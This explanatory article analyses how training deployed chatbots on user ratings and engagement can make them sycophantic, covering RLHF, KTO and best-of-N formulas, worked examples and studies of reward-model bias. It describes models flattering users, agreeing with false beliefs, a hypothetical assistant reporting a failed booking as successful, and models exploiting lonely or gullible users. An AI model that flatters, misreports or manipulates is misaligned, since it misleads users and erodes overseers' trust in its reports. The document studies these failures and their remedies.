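# How user satisfaction signals distort the training of deployed dialogue agents

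## From user ratings to model updates

ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI are dialogue agents, computer programs that answer people in conversation. Each runs on a large language model, a system that learned to produce text from a very large body of examples. The makers keep training these models after release. They collect user satisfaction signals, which are traces of how people received the answers, such as a thumbs-up, an annoyed reply or a return visit the next day, and use them to decide what the next version should do more or less often. Deliberate ratings are called explicit feedback, while reactions that a company infers from behaviour, such as a user rewording a request that went badly, are implicit feedback.

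Companies have sound reasons to train on these signals. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that user feedback costs the provider nothing, satisfied users are good for business, and a model trained this way could adapt to each person's needs. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), based on work at Meta, adds that the usual alternative is to pay expert annotators, who follow set guidelines and may not want what ordinary users want.

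Still, a thumbs-up is evidence that a response pleased the user and only indirectly that it served them well. The best-known way to please users without serving them well is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating them when the agent should correct, qualify or resist what they say.

### The training loop

The loop starts when a deployed model answers a prompt. Researchers call the model a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The user sees one response sampled according to these probabilities.

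The company then logs the conversation and any signals it produced. Users' consent settings partly determine which conversations enter the training data. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on consumers' chats unless they opt out, but a thumbs rating can bring the entire conversation into training even if the user has opted out. Under a similar rule in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole conversation behind a rating for up to five years, detaches it from the user's ID, and may train on it. A rating therefore labels a conversation and, for some users, also determines whether it is in the data at all.

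Companies then filter the data. They remove personal details and may discard examples that look broken or unsafe, and these choices affect what the model learns. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on live user interactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they at first discarded every example in which the model issued an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed command to read a file or run a program. Discarded examples could never earn a negative reward, so training favoured broken commands on tasks where the model was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. At Meta, Han and colleagues had data that penalised appropriate refusals, because users rarely react warmly to any refusal. Filtering with a safety classifier barely helped, and the team kept most of the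 data and relied on a separate safety score during training.

The company can use the filtered ratings to fit a reward model, which predicts from past feedback how well a response will be received, and then train the policy to score highly on it. Or it can train the policy on the ratings directly. Both methods are forms of preference optimisation, which makes well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely. User signals are seldom the only ones used at this stage. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a weighted mix that includes correctness and safety as well as whether users like the answer.

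Before release, the candidate usually goes through offline evaluations and then an A/B test, a live comparison that randomly assigns users to different versions. If it does well, it replaces the old version, and its conversations become the next round of logs.

The A/B test is often a weak check because companies judge it on the same sort of signal they trained the model on. A model that has learned feedback gaming, which is behaviour that earns good ratings without serving the user, is likely to do well in such a test.

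The speed of the loop varies a great deal. Cursor can ship a new Composer checkpoint as often as every five hours. Jackson and colleagues argue that a short cycle lowers the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps, because the feedback concerns the model in training or one almost identical to it. But every cycle is also another chance for drift, an unintended change over successive updates.

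### What the signals record and miss

| Signal | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A deliberate verdict on one response | Everyone who pressed nothing; the reason for the press; errors the user did not notice |
| Emoji reaction | A moment of warmth | Accuracy; the difference between a good answer and a pleasant goodbye |
| Dissatisfied follow-up | A complaint, a correction or a reworded request | Users who leave without complaining |
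| Conversation length | How long the user kept going | Whether the user was absorbed, stuck or emotionally attached |
| Retention | That the user came back | Which response brought them back, and whether the habit is good for them |
| Edits kept | That the user left the model's work in place | Faults that surface later; work the model avoided |

Follow-up messages are the most detailed form of user feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses a scheme from earlier work to sort the negative ones into four types: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and explains how to fix it, or asks for something the answer left out. A fifth category, praise, is rare.

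A model can be trained on a user's complaint even without a rating. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a bare yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and repeats the instruction. The paper's method shows the model the original prompt again along with the complaint, then uses what the model would now write to correct its earlier response.

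User feedback is hard to recognise. Liu and colleagues labelled every user turn in about a hundred conversations by hand, then had GPT-4o-mini do the same. Even with their improved instructions, the model found only about 36% of the turns that contained feedback. Praise also doesn't always indicate a good response, since some of it came from users pleased that the model had not refused an inappropriate request.

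Conversation length is probably the hardest signal to interpret. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), a study of chatbots on the Chai Research platform, was an early example of using it as a training label, with retries and star ratings as alternatives. The study assumed that people talk longer to a chatbot they find engaging, which is plausible for entertainment but doubtful for an assistant. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) notes that long conversations can go with inefficiency or a struggling user. In the chat logs behind *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. This correlation comes from a troubled set of conversations, so it can't show that romance prolongs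 chats in general, but it does show that a long chat isn't necessarily a healthy one.

Retention raises the same doubt over a longer period. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. A company spokesperson said that a returning user shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That will often be right, but dependent users also come back. Many things besides a single response also affect whether someone returns next week, and Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals are much harder for a reward model to predict.

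Kept edits come closest to measuring the quality of the agent's work. In an A/B test of a Composer update, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. But this signal is also incomplete, because code that the model never writes can't count against it. Jackson and colleagues saw Composer shift towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. They noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and changed the reward. They write that the rate of edits would otherwise have dropped steeply.

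### From ratings to a training objective

To train on feedback, a company has to turn it into a number. The standard tool for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response *y* to a prompt *x* has a score *r*(*x*, *y*) and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other:

P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

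If two responses to a prompt have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting a reward model means adjusting its scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only gaps between responses to the same prompt matter, so adding the same amount to all their scores doesn't affect these probabilities. The score measures what raters prefer, whatever their reasons, so if they prefer responses that agree with them, those responses score well.

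When a user gives an answer a thumbs up or down, nobody rates the alternative that the model might have given. A company can still train the reward model on these single ratings, as a classifier that predicts the rating from the conversation. To measure how much accuracy this loses, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons, kept one response at random from each pair, and trained a classifier on what was left. It ranked pairs of answers only 3% less accurately than a model trained on the full pairs, which is encouraging for the unpaired format. But the labels came from annotators whose task was to compare both answers, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when raters choose what to rate.

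Once there is a reward, training changes the policy to earn more of it. Simply maximising the score would be a mistake, because a reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it learned from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that a penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the policy within that range. It also stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. In the form that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use, the training objective is to maximise

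expected reward − (1/β) × KL(new policy ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the average log ratio of a response's new probability to its original one, taken over responses drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The optimisation strength is β. Raising it weakens the penalty and pushes the policy harder towards high reward. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(β*r*) and rescales the results to add up to one.

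Here and below, a larger β means a harder push, but many papers use β for the inverse quantity. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, multiply the penalty by β, so a larger β means a gentler push in their notation, and their 0.1 corresponds to 10 in the formula above.

Some methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains directly on pairs of answers. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline, and makes the largest corrections where the current model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

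Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) can train a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed the method, described in *KTO*, for single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. It measures how much more probable a response has become since the start of training and compares that with a reference point, an estimate of how far the model has moved overall. Training pushes desirable responses above the reference point and undesirable ones below it. Developers can weight the two labels differently to make up for a shortage of either, and the method copes well with imbalance. With one 7-billion-parameter model, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples, and KTO still outperformed direct preference optimisation (DPO).

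KTO also largely ignores examples that fit the current model very badly. Ethayarajh and colleagues observe that this helps when the label is wrong but hurts when the example is difficult and important. This trade-off is hard to manage with user data, because an accurate rating from one of the few users who noticed an error can look just like a rating button pressed by mistake.

A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Increasing N has much the same effect as increasing β.

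### How users differ from paid annotators

Most of these methods were developed for paid annotators. A company chooses the annotators, gives them guidelines, and decides which answers they judge. They usually compare two responses to a prompt that someone else wrote, and they judge every pair they are assigned.

Rating is optional, and users rarely do it. On Meta AI, about 0.1% of the model's messages receive a heart. Users who rate messages may differ from those who don't, and the same user may rate some kinds of answers but not others.

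Users also rate answers to their own prompts, which makes their ratings author-coupled feedback. This matters most when the prompt contains the user's own opinion, plan or writing. Someone who wrote a business plan has a personal stake in how it is judged, unlike an annotator who reads a stranger's plan.

Users also rate assistants without seeing everything they do. Suppose an assistant tries to book a flight, the booking system returns an error, and the assistant reports success. The user sees only the assistant's message and may well reward it. Williams and colleagues list this limited view among several reasons user feedback goes wrong, along with users' short-term focus, desire for validation and, in some cases, malice. They think much of this also applies to paid annotators, who have limited knowledge and can be fooled too.

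Users are easier to exploit than annotators, though, because their earlier messages may reveal that they are lonely, gullible or firmly on one side in politics. Training can then produce a model that behaves differently with different people. A model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so any trick it learns has to work on annotators in general. Annotators lose this protection when they hold the conversations themselves, because their messages also reveal information about them.

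### A worked example of self-selection

The numbers in this example are invented. A model answers 2,000 prompts in which the user has made a mistake. Half of its answers flatter the user and half correct the mistake.

| | Answers | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | No rating | Approval among raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 978 | 91% |
| Correcting | 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 985 | 33% |

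The ratings alone can't show which kind of answer satisfied users more, because only 37 of the 2,000 answers have a rating. Among those 37, users approved of 91% of the flattering answers and 33% of the correcting ones. Depending on what the users who left no rating thought, true satisfaction could be anywhere from 2% to 99.8% for the flattering answers and from 0.5% to 99% for the correcting ones.

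Users might even be equally satisfied with the two kinds of answer. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 users in each group were satisfied. The ratings in the table would still result if satisfied users were four times as likely to press thumbs-up after flattery as after a correction, and dissatisfied users were five times as likely to press thumbs-down after a correction as after flattery. Being told you are wrong is annoying, and annoyed users are more likely to leave a rating. Collecting more ratings this way wouldn't help, because a larger sample would only measure the same skewed habits more precisely.

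A classifier trained on the 37 rated answers would score each kind of answer by its log-odds of approval, the scale that the Bradley-Terry model uses. The odds are 10 to 1 for flattery and 1 to 2 for correction, so their scores differ by about 3. With β = 1, the best policy under the training objective flatters 95% of the time, up from 50%. If silence counts as a "no", flattery gets a thumbs-up 2% of the time and correction 0.5%, and the new policy still flatters in about 80% of cases.

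The change would then pass the A/B test. If users' rating habits stay the same, the version that flatters 95% of the time raises thumbs-ups from 12.5 to about 19 per 1,000 answers and cuts thumbs-downs from 6 to between 2 and 3. Evidence against the change also becomes scarcer, because only about 48 of the next 1,000 answers correct the user, and at the old rates fewer than one of those gets any rating.

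User feedback can distort training in three ways. Companies can mistake agreeableness for satisfaction, so that training on approval makes a model more sycophantic. Popularity loops can form when responses that are already common or well liked get more of the feedback and become even more common, regardless of their quality. Users can also engage in feedback poisoning, rating in bad faith to change how the model behaves for other people.

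## Formal analysis: when training on approval increases agreement

In the self-selection example, training raised the model's rate of flattery from 50% to 95%. How far training pushes a model towards agreement depends on which of its existing answers the reward favours, and Shapira and colleagues worked out the exact condition under which agreement increases. They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreeing with a false belief that the user states or implies. This excludes general flattery and mistakes the model would have made without any hint from the user.

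In one of their prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds that they think so but aren't sure. The correct answer is no. Suppose the starting model agrees with the user in 30% of its responses and corrects them in the other 70%, and that 60% of raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. These percentages are hypothetical. For simplicity, suppose also that all agreeing responses share one reward and all corrections share another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward for agreeing is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405.

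### From reward to behaviour

The best policy under the training objective multiplies each response's starting probability by a weight, e^(β*r*), then rescales by dividing by *Z*, the average weight of the starting model's responses.

Let *A* be 1 when a response agrees with the false belief and 0 when it corrects it. The old agreement rate is the average of *A* over the starting model's responses. The new rate is the average of *A* × e^(β*r*) over the same responses, divided by *Z*. Subtracting one from the other gives

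new rate − old rate = Cov(*A*, e^(β*r*)) / *Z*

Cov is the covariance, the average of a product minus the product of the averages. It is positive when agreeing responses have larger weights e^(β*r*) on average than correcting ones. Since *Z* is always positive, training increases agreement on a prompt exactly when this covariance is positive. The identity holds for any bounded measure of behaviour, such as length or hedging, and for any fixed reward, including the score of a classifier trained on thumbs-ups.

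With only two groups of responses, the covariance becomes easier to read. Let *p* be the old agreement rate, and let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be the average weights of the agreeing and correcting responses. Then

new rate − old rate = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

Equivalently, training multiplies the odds of agreement by *m*₁/*m*₀. In the muscle example, this ratio is 1.5^β and the starting odds are 3 to 7. At β = 1, the odds become 4.5 to 7, an agreement rate of 39%. At β = 5, the odds grow 7.6-fold and the rate reaches 76.5%. The raters' preference was only 60 to 40, but the objective doesn't cap the agreement rate at 60%, and a larger β would bring it close to 100%.

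The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the starting model agrees half the time and zero when it always or never agrees. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is practically immune. That is right when β is small but too optimistic when β is large, because training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor whatever the starting rate. With the same reward gap, a model that agrees 1% of the time would agree 1.5% of the time at β = 1, 7% at β = 5 and 37% at β = 10.

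When β is small, e^(β*r*) is close to 1 + β*r*, and the change in the agreement rate is approximately

β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (mean reward of agreeing responses − mean reward of correcting responses)

The difference in parentheses is the mean reward gap. For weak optimisation, its sign alone determines whether agreement rises or falls. For the muscle example at β = 1, the approximation gives 38.5%, compared with the exact value of 39.1%.

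Under stronger optimisation, average scores can mislead because exponential weights favour the few highest-scoring responses. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 3. Agreeing responses then score 0.85 higher on average. From a starting rate of 30%, agreement rises to 37% at β = 1 but falls to 13% at β = 2, where the highest-scoring corrections receive most of the weight. Conversely, a few very high-scoring agreeing responses could increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average.

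Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule. Let *U* be the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than a given response. Choosing the best of N changes the agreement rate by

N × Cov(*A*, *U*^(N−1))

As N grows, *U*^(N−1) shrinks towards zero for all but the top-scoring responses, so selection favours traits common among them. This formula describes the procedure exactly, whereas the result for training assumes a perfect optimiser.

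Choosing the highest-scoring of N drafts depends only on how the drafts rank. In the muscle example, every agreeing response outscores every correction, so the chosen draft agrees unless all N are corrections. The agreement rate is 1 − 0.7^N, or 51% with two drafts and 76% with four, and it would be the same if the reward gap were 0.001. In training, the size of the gap also matters, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies.

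### When a majority for agreement is not enough

When the reward is based on people's comparisons, the reward gap comes from their preferences. Shapira and colleagues summarise these preferences in a mixed-pair bias statistic, which is the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, taken over random pairs of such responses to the same prompt. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, each log-odds value is the difference between the two responses' rewards, so the statistic equals the mean reward gap.

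Because the statistic averages log-odds, not percentages, a majority for agreement doesn't guarantee a positive gap. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the mixed pairs, and only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the log-odds are +0.405 in the first group and −4.6 in the second, for a weighted average of about −0.09. Gentle training on these preferences would therefore make the model slightly less sycophantic.

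The effect of stronger optimisation depends on why those pairs are lopsided. If a tenth of the agreeing responses are terrible, training soon eliminates them and keeps the agreeing responses that raters mildly like, so agreement rises from 30% to 37% at β = 1. If instead a tenth of the corrections are superb, training strongly favours those, and agreement falls to 4%. The bias statistic and the 54% majority are the same in both cases, so the statistic reliably indicates the direction of weak optimisation but not the result of strong optimisation.

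A positive bias statistic can fail to predict an increase in agreement, even for weak optimisation, if no set of scores reproduces the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which raters' preferences form a cycle. Raters prefer one agreeing response to correction A 98% of the time, correction A to correction B 94% of the time, and correction B to the agreeing response 64% of the time. The bias statistic is +0.32, but the best-fitting reward has a mean gap of −0.07.

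They also prove a bound on the effect of errors in the fitted probabilities. Suppose all the actual and fitted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted ones are wrong by ε on average. The mean reward gap is then at least the bias statistic minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With probabilities between 10% and 90%, a bias of 0.405 guarantees a positive gap only if the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points. This is a demanding standard for a reward model, though the gap may well be positive even when the error is larger.

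### The smallest penalty that prevents the increase

The analysis also leads to a remedy, which requires that the trained model agree no more often than the starting model did on prompts with a false belief. Many policies satisfy this rule, including one that ignores the feedback altogether. Shapira and colleagues choose the qualifying policy closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced, to keep as much as possible of what training taught.

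The divergence between the two policies has two parts. One measures the difference in how often they agree with the user, and the other measures differences in how they divide probability among the agreeing responses and among the corrections. The closest policy keeps the proportions within each group unchanged, so the second part is zero. It only shifts probability from the agreeing group to the correcting group until the agreement rate returns to its original value.

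Subtracting a constant λ from the reward of every agreeing response does exactly this. It multiplies all their weights by e^(−βλ) and so leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Agreement returns to its starting rate when e^(−βλ) × *m*₁ = *m*₀, which gives

λ = (1/β) × ln(*m*₁/*m*₀)

If *m*₁ is no larger than *m*₀, training doesn't increase agreement and the penalty is zero.

In the muscle example, *m*₁/*m*₀ is 1.5^β, so λ is ln 1.5 = 0.405 for every β. This penalty cancels the reward gap, and the model goes back to agreeing 30% of the time. When scores vary within a group, the right penalty usually depends on β. In the example where 5% of corrections are outstanding, the right penalty is 0.33 at β = 1 and zero at β = 2.

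This penalty only keeps training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. A model that already agrees with a false belief 30% of the time would still be a poor adviser. To apply the penalty, a company needs a detector that reliably recognises agreement. It also needs to know which beliefs are false, because penalising all agreement would also penalise confirming true ones. A separate λ for each prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps the average agreement rate from rising, although the rate on individual prompts can still go up.

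They didn't train a model with the penalty, but other experiments suggest that penalties of this kind work. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used a reward model that scores responses on named criteria, including sycophancy. The fitted reward favoured sycophancy, even though the preference data came from a model following a written constitution that discourages it. In the test, models assessed the same text after the user said they liked or disliked it. Penalising sycophancy made three models less sensitive to the user's opinion, even on kinds of text left out of training.

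Penalising agreement could also change other behaviours, and these side effects are harder to rule out. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length while training a small Llama model, its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. They also examined eight models' responses to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post, so discouraging agreement might also encourage long answers. In the exact solution, such shifts come only from the changed balance between agreeing and correcting responses, but this isn't guaranteed in real training.

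### Reward gaps in public reward models

To find out how often a reward gap favours agreement in practice, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions with a user's opinion attached. The user either tentatively suggested an answer or challenged the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

The experiment used 128 responses to each prompt, 64 generated under a system instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses. On about 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher mean reward. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer.

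Correction still scored higher on most prompts. The overall effect of training depends on the size of the reward gaps and how often the starting model already agrees, so a minority of prompts could still increase average agreement. However, the 30–40% figure may overstate the problem. A response written under instructions to support the user may sound warmer or more assertive, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have responded partly to style. Also, one listed template has the user suggest the correct answer, and one sample prompt asks for the model's favourite colour, so not all the agreement was necessarily with a false belief.

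To test whether the gap predicts behaviour, they then split the prompts by the sign of the mean gap and ran best-of-N on new responses from a different model, which was given no instructions to agree or correct. As N grew, the chosen responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

Part of this result is almost automatic, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the winners. But it shows that a gap measured on staged responses carries over to another model's ordinary responses, and that the mean was a good enough guide even though extreme scores could, in theory, make it unreliable. Shapira and colleagues also found that a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the model it started from. This is weaker evidence, because it compares only one existing pair of models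 and doesn't isolate the effect of the measured gaps.

Newer reward models have the same weakness to varying degrees. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, four of them close to the state of the art. They kept only questions on which the reward model favoured the right answer when the user made no suggestion, so an inability to identify the right answer couldn't explain the errors. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. The oldest model had the highest rate, but one of the recent ones reached 58%. The researchers also tried to remove the part of each model's internal activity that tracked agreement with the user, but they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong answers without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

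### Users who rate answers to their own prompts

Raters may favour agreement because they like a supportive tone even when they don't share the belief, or because they hold the same false belief and think the agreeing answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues call the second possibility self-agreement. If it matters much, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. The researchers therefore conjecture that such author-coupled feedback produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than ratings from independent annotators.

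The choice of raters alone can determine whether training raises or lowers agreement. Suppose people who believe that muscle turns into fat prefer the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 30% of the time. If a fifth of annotators hold the belief, annotators as a whole prefer agreement 40% of the time, and training on their preferences at β = 1 lowers the model's agreement rate from 30% to 22%. But the users who write prompts stating this belief all hold it, so training on their preferences instead raises the rate from 30% to 63%.

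This coupling is built in when a company trains on user ratings. It could be weaker than the example suggests, because a user who says "I'm really not sure" may welcome a correction, and a user who has to act on the answer has more reason than an annotator to care whether it is right. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the conjecture, and existing datasets aren't enough to settle it.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. The difference was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts. It was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries. This ordering gives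 the conjecture little support. The order changes for moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, with differences of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. However, the datasets also differ in their instructions and the kinds of claims they contain, so either pattern could have other causes.

The Community Alignment data could support a better comparison. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), its annotators first rated responses to prompts they were given and then responses to prompts they wrote themselves, so researchers could compare the same people's ratings in both cases. Order and subject matter would still confound the comparison. A cleaner experiment would have each prompt's writer and other people judge the same pairs of responses.

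Users might also reward agreement without preferring it, because they check some answers less carefully. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models a company that wants its model to look reliable and users who are unsure how reliable it is. If users are more likely to check answers that surprise them, answers close to their views get less scrutiny. When the company advertises high enough precision, this selective checking alone makes the model sycophantic, and removing direct rewards for agreement from training doesn't remove the incentive. The same habit could distort ratings, since users are less likely to withhold a thumbs-up over an error that confirms what they already thought. The covariance would then favour agreement even if every user wanted the truth.

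### What the idealisations leave out

The link from preferences to rewards assumes unlimited comparison data and a reward model flexible enough to fit the data perfectly. Under these assumptions, Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy comes from people's preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling. Real reward models can add their own bias, so a reward gap does not prove that raters wanted agreement. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models skewed towards sycophancy and were poorly calibrated to human judgements.

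The result for training also assumes exact optimisation, with the best policy found separately for every prompt. In that setting, rewards for confirming true beliefs can't affect how the model handles false ones. An actual language model uses the same parameters for all prompts and may learn a general habit of agreeing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility for preference data with many valid claims, which may reward agreement for good reasons but still train the model to agree in general. The formulas don't account for this effect, which could make a model more sycophantic even when raters prefer correction on every prompt with a false belief.

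The covariance identity works equally well whether agreement is scored as yes-or-no or on a graded scale, but the bias statistic and the simple formula for the penalty need two clear groups. Many conversations don't divide that clearly, because a response can agree by leaving out a concern, and a claim can be contested or impossible to verify. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use seven types of response, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and judge separately whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

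Finally, the analysis covers a single round of training, but a deployed model goes through many. If raters' preferences stayed the same and each trained model became the next starting point, five rounds at β = 1 would take the muscle example to 76.5%, the same as one round at β = 5.

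## Popularity loops: models, simulations and measurements

Repeated training can narrow a model's answers even if no user wants flattery or rates in bad faith. Three mechanisms drive these popularity loops. In compounding, each round of training starts from the previous round's model, so small shifts accumulate. Aggregation combines everyone's tastes into one score, which can override a minority's preferences. Exposure limits the evidence because users can rate only the responses they see.

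### Ten rounds of a mild preference

Suppose people often ask a chatbot to explain inflation. Answer A uses an everyday analogy, and answer B uses figures. Both are accurate, and the starting model gives each half the time. If 60% of users prefer A, each round of training at β = 1 multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, as in the muscle example, so after *k* rounds the odds are 1.5^*k*.

| Rounds | Odds of A to B | Share of answers that are A | Users who get the answer they prefer |
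|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 52% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 69% | 54% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 88% | 58% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 98% | 60% |

Every update raises the share of users who get the answer they prefer, so every update should do well in an A/B test. But all the gains go to people who prefer A. The 40% who prefer B start with an even chance of getting it and end with a chance below 2%. A model that worked out which explanation each person wanted could please everyone, but it can't learn to do this from pooled ratings if nothing in the conversation indicates which one a person prefers.

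After the first round, the model's answers match users' preferences exactly, at 60 to 40. The mismatch begins in the second round, which applies the same preference to a model that already reflects it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the general condition for a match in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. At β = 1, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a policy on a reward model, reproduces the split in people's preferences only if the starting model gives every valid response the same probability. Otherwise the starting imbalance carries over.

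Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a minority's preferred response almost disappears. It can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. When they drew pairs of responses from two small language models, the starting model often gave nearly all of a pair's combined probability to one response. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since a longer text usually has a much lower probability. That makes the finding hard to interpret, because two differently worded responses can express the same opinion.

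One proposed method replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across responses. The best policy then depends only on the reward, so A would stay at 60% however many rounds the company ran. In its pure form, the method made one of the models produce largely meaningless text, so a modified version keeps the ordinary penalty for responses that are very unlikely under the starting model. This version cut the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for one model and 41% for the other. These results come from single rounds of training, and the modified version may do little for an answer that the starting model has almost stopped giving.

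Compounding doesn't require a reward model either. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which people pick their favourite from several outputs and the next model learns to imitate the picks. The analysis was motivated by image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures per request. As the number of options grows, *t* rounds become equivalent to one round of RLHF with a KL penalty of weight 1/*t*, so the penalty weakens and the push towards high reward grows with every round. With only two options per choice, the process is slower, and A would reach 89% after ten rounds instead of 98%. If the loop runs indefinitely on the picks alone, the model ends up producing only the highest-scoring outputs that the original model could produce.

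Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the loop stays within a bounded distance of the original data if every round includes some of that data. In the inflation example, with many options per choice, A's share would settle at 59% if half of each round's training data came from the original model, and at 87% if only a tenth did. A company could also restart every round from the original model. If preferences didn't change, A's share would then be 60% after ten rounds, the same as after one.

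### When one score stands for many people

In the inflation example, getting the other explanation is only a small loss. The loss can be much larger in other cases, and a comparison between two answers doesn't record its size. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's ratings but is missing from the reward model's input. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

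Suppose 80% of the customers have high incomes and everyone votes for the version they prefer. The version that mentions the grant then wins 20% of comparisons. If the chatbot starts by mentioning it half the time, training at β = 1 reduces that to 20% after one round, 6% after two and 1.5% after three. Now suppose the information benefits each low-income student by 10 points and annoys everyone else by 1 point. Mentioning the grant then benefits customers by 1.2 points on average, but training on their votes still nearly eliminates it.

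Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry method ranks more than two answers by Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an answer to each alternative. This ranking can differ from majority rule. Suppose 55% of users rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 45% rank them B, C, A. A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and 55% with C. B wins only 45% against A but all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 72.5%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although a majority prefers A to both alternatives.

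That may be a good outcome, since nobody ranks B last. But if the model stops producing C, users compare only A and B, and A gets the higher score. The theorem assumes that people compare all pairs of answers equally often, whereas a deployed model mostly collects feedback on the answers it already tends to give. As the model's output changes, its ranking of the same answers can change too, even if no user's preferences do.

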